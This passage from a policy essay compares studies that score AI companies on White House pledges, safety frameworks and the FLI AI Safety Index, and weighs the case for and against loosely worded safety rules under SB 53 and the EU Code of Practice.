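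GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of a "safe harbor" that gives companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency limited power to adjust the definition as officials learn which events matter. They accept that a wider definition means more reports. They suggest keeping most reports simple and allowing more time for events that don't need an urgent response.

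In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Neither depends on whether an event was a critical safety incident, so the state can sue even though its own officials had placed the break-in below the reporting threshold. The lawsuit may also give the state more information, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, while an SB 53 report need only include a short description.

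## Comparing companies, and the case for and against loose wording

A lawsuit can uncover what one company did in one case, but not how that company compares with its rivals or whether loose wording tends to produce loose practice. Three groups of researchers have tried to compare companies more broadly by scoring each one on dozens of commitments or practices.

### How the scores work

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. It applied them to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the wording described. Leaks and news reports didn't count. The results describe the companies as they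 were two years ago.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator using the same collection of documents, and agreed on 76% of them. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, so the disagreement rate is a rough measure of how much room the wording left for interpretation.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged only what twelve companies had written in their safety frameworks. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company scored lower for saying it "may consider" a step than for promising to take it.

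The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators that range from benchmark scores to whistleblower policies and military contracts. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. A few indicators have little to do with a company's safety work, such as whether it answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

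| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| Apple | 13% | Not scored | Not graded |
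| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | None published | F |

The mean score for the White House pledges was 53%, and the median for the frameworks was 18%. The companies rank in a fairly similar order on both, but their scores are very different. OpenAI scored 83% when researchers looked for evidence that it had done something under each phrase of a pledge, and 33% when they compared its written promises with what they would expect of an airline or a nuclear operator. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think OpenAI had kept nearly all its promises, or that it had barely begun.

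Meta scored slightly higher than Google for its framework because Meta describes specific threat scenarios and makes firmer promises about monitoring. But it falls behind Google in the index, which also covers research and other practices.

The similar rankings are also weaker evidence than they look. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, so its grades in that domain don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

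### Where companies scored lowest

Companies averaged 35% on red teaming, which was among the weaker areas of the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues scored it with three indicators. Seven of the 16 companies showed that they had done internal red teaming, and eight showed that they had done external red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering all five subjects named in the pledge.

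| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 33% | Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

The scoring may not have been entirely consistent. Amazon didn't get the point for coverage because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. But when they explained why Anthropic got the point, they mentioned only national security, weapons of mass destruction, and trust and safety.

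Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A table in the same paper gives the average as 23%, because Palantir has full marks there but none in the text. Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no images or audio, such as Anthropic, received the points automatically.

Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment in the safety frameworks to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and the others scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. This is consistent with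 METR's disclosure that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.

In the index, no company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also noted that no company had run a human uplift study on the flagship model they were grading. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute when outside testing took place relative to internal use. It said this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers counted the delay as a weakness. Companies that did not provide this information may have done the same or worse.

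### Why a low score may reflect secrecy

All three sets of scores depend mainly on what companies disclose. Adobe, for example, red teamed its image generator, Firefly, but earned no point for internal red teaming because its documents didn't make clear which risks it had covered. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the White House pledges didn't require companies to publish evidence of compliance.

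Companies can most easily justify secrecy about security, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But at least one company gave enough public evidence to satisfy each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

Mistral is harder to judge. It has published no safety framework and came last in the index, but it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't require companies to publish their full frameworks. Mistral may have a serious framework that outside graders can't see, or it may have very little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

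Scores can also be too high. Stelling and colleagues give credit for having a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. These companies may have found better ways to manage risk. Strong promises may also be easier for them to make, because a company with weaker models is less likely to have to act on a promise to halt.

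### The case for latitude

Defenders of loose wording argue that if nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, companies will invent whatever number the law requires. The SaferAI scores give this argument some support. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. They suggest that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, whereas companies can borrow good governance from older industries.

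Critics can cite the same figures. Immature science is a reason for latitude in setting risk thresholds, but not in deciding who can stop a release or whether to have an internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although banks have long had both.

Another argument for loose wording is that developers know the most about their own models. Scott Singer and colleagues rely on it in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They write that California lets companies design their own risk management because the companies have much of the expertise. In return, companies disclose their evidence and the state checks their claims. Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4 supports the argument. The company could trace a fault in early versions to missing training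 examples because it had the training data and the unfinished versions. An outside inspector with only the finished model would probably have missed the cause.

The weakness of this argument is that a company with much better information than its regulator can also mislead the regulator more easily. The bargain depends on verification, the less developed half of SB 53. Legislators removed the audits from the bill, and California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. Singer and colleagues accept that the state must strengthen its ability to conduct evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. That doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but it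 is relevant to their recommendation of trust.

Defenders of loose wording also argue that fixed rules go out of date. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": regulating early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. If a 2023 law had required companies to use a particular hacking benchmark, they might still be running it long after every leading model had passed. The EU's compute threshold has become outdated in a similar way.

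But loose terms also go out of date, as "current industry frontier" did once better models appeared. A company that can update its promises can also weaken them. In Zhu's study of framework revisions, most of the commitments that changed materially were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Some precise rules, such as a duty to state how long testers had and which version of the model they used, should make as much sense in 2030 as they do now.

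The most ambitious argument for loose wording is that it helps produce better rules later. Companies try different methods under a loose rule and publish what they did, rivals copy what works, and regulators eventually turn it into a standard. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that fits this account in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. They compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. So the drafters were mostly asking for things that several companies had already described in some form.

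That finding is less impressive than it may sound because, as the researchers note, a relevant passage doesn't prove compliance. The low framework scores, from a study with the same lead author, don't contradict it, because five companies may each describe part of a measure without any of them committing to all of it.

The mapping also doesn't show that the drafters chose those measures because of disclosure. Even if it did, a standard taken from current practice may require only what companies are already comfortable doing. Under SB 53, a company can also reduce its risk of a fine by leaving its most ambitious promises out of its framework.

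The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) offers a partial solution for the EU. On the think tank's reading of the Code, companies can't establish the "state of the art" just by agreeing among themselves. Outside experts would have to validate a method, for example through peer review or by reproducing the results. The method would also have to be feasible, proportionate to the risk and open to independent checking. The AI Office would decide which methods met these tests and keep a register of them. The standard could then rise without a new law, and companies would not decide alone when it did. The AI Office would still depend on companies to share their best methods.

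### The case against latitude

Critics object most to letting the same company define a term, choose the test, interpret the result and then announce that it has complied. Each step may be reasonable, but small generous choices at each one can add up to a lenient assessment. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, makes leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

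When Wang and colleagues checked companies' accounts of how they had kept the White House pledges, they found that some had judged themselves generously. Meta counted publishing information about its models as keeping its promise to share information with companies and governments, but the researchers thought the promise required sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that these covered its AI systems. These readings aren't absurd, but they required nothing new of the companies.

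Defenders of loose wording reply that somebody has to judge, and that outsiders usually know less than the companies do. Some companies have also promised outside checks. G42 committed to yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for roughly yearly reviews by a third party. But Anthropic limited those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its process without assessing whether the process worked.

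Publication also helps, because critics can compare a company's conduct with what it published. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began this way, although critics could make their case only because the requirement at issue was fairly specific.

The other main objection is that competition rewards narrow readings. Suppose two companies promise "adequate" testing before release, and one tests for a week while the other tests for six. Both can claim to have kept the promise, but the faster company reaches customers five weeks earlier. The slower one will then be under pressure to decide that a week is adequate too, so the standard can fall even if both companies act in good faith.

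xAI's first safety framework may illustrate this pressure. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The final version also replaced many uses of "would" with "may". In the draft, for instance, xAI had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August text says only that it "may" do so. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. If the thresholds had been binding, however, the company would have had to respond to them.

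Companies make the problem worse with clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival does. One of the index's reviewers concluded that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

Defenders of loose wording can point out that companies don't always take the narrowest reading. Anthropic and OpenAI applied costly biological safeguards before they had proof that their models needed them, although no law required it. Wang and colleagues, who favour more precise commitments, accept that voluntary measures leave companies free to pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. A precise rule can encourage companies to focus on that risk and do only what the rule requires. A company told to give testers at least 20 business days may give them exactly 20, even when testing the model properly would take 40.

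These are fair points, but they apply best to the companies that needed the least pressure. Critics of loose wording are more worried about the companies further down the table, which can use the same terms to justify doing much less. A common minimum would also help careful developers, because their rivals could no longer save time by testing less.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The government wouldn't have to dictate the method. For red teaming, a company could choose its own testers and techniques but would have to report the hours spent, the version tested, the success rate of attacks and any changes it made as a result. Even someone who thinks the science is immature could accept these requirements. The two sides would find it harder to agree on pass marks, such as how many successful jailbreaks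 should block a release, because there the lack of good measurements is a real obstacle.

### Whether precise terms went with better practice

None of these studies directly tests whether precise wording improves safety. The data on the White House pledges do allow two rough comparisons.

One comparison can be made within the red-teaming commitment, where the same companies signed the same pledge but some parts are more specific than others. About half the companies passed the fairly loose indicators for internal and external red teaming, while only two of the 16 passed the indicator that lists five subjects. By contrast, 12 companies, including Apple, received a pass for the very broad promise to advance AI safety research.

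The more specific indicator therefore produced lower scores, but that isn't evidence that specific wording made anyone's testing worse. The list of subjects made omissions visible, and without it the researchers couldn't have marked Amazon down for showing no tests of self-replication. A vague promise can produce a high score simply because nearly everything satisfies it, so comparing scores for vague and precise promises is a poor way to judge which ones improve practice.

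The other comparison is between the companies that signed in July 2023 and those that signed that September. The September companies averaged 45%, compared with 69% for the July companies, even though the September companies had a clearer rule about which models the pledge covered. This is weak evidence that clearer wording did harm, because the July group included most of the leading developers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' practices already matched the pledges better. The researchers also scored each company on its flagship model, whichever rule applied, so the difference in wording had little chance to affect the result.

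Differences in company size could make comparisons like these misleading. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, most of them very large companies, averaged 74% on the White House pledges, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. A large developer can more easily afford specialist testers and people to write up their work. But size can't fully explain the scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and the much smaller Anthropic came second. How central frontier models are to a company's business may matter more than its size.

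Legal force also makes the effect of wording hard to isolate, because precise terms often appear in texts with penalties behind them, while the loosest ones are in voluntary pledges. If companies that signed the EU Code now give outside testers more time, the reason could be the figure of 20 business days, the threat of a fine or both. It is too early to conclude from Mistral's F that signing a detailed code changes little, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the duties behind the Code.

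The hardest factor to separate out is that rules copy what companies already do. SB 53 builds on frameworks that the main developers had already published, and much of the draft Code had precedents in company documents. If a precise rule is modelled on the existing practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, both will largely comply on its first day. Precise wording would then be strongly linked to good practice even if the rule had changed nothing. Any real effect should be easiest to see in companies that were behind when the rule arrived. xAI began publishing its model cards on the day of release, but it started before SB 53 took effect.

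A better test would follow the same companies, under the same penalties, as a term became more precise. The EU may provide one if the AI Office issues guidance on what "state of the art" requires. Researchers could then compare the evaluations in companies' Model Reports from before and after it. They would need the AI Office's help because the full reports are confidential.
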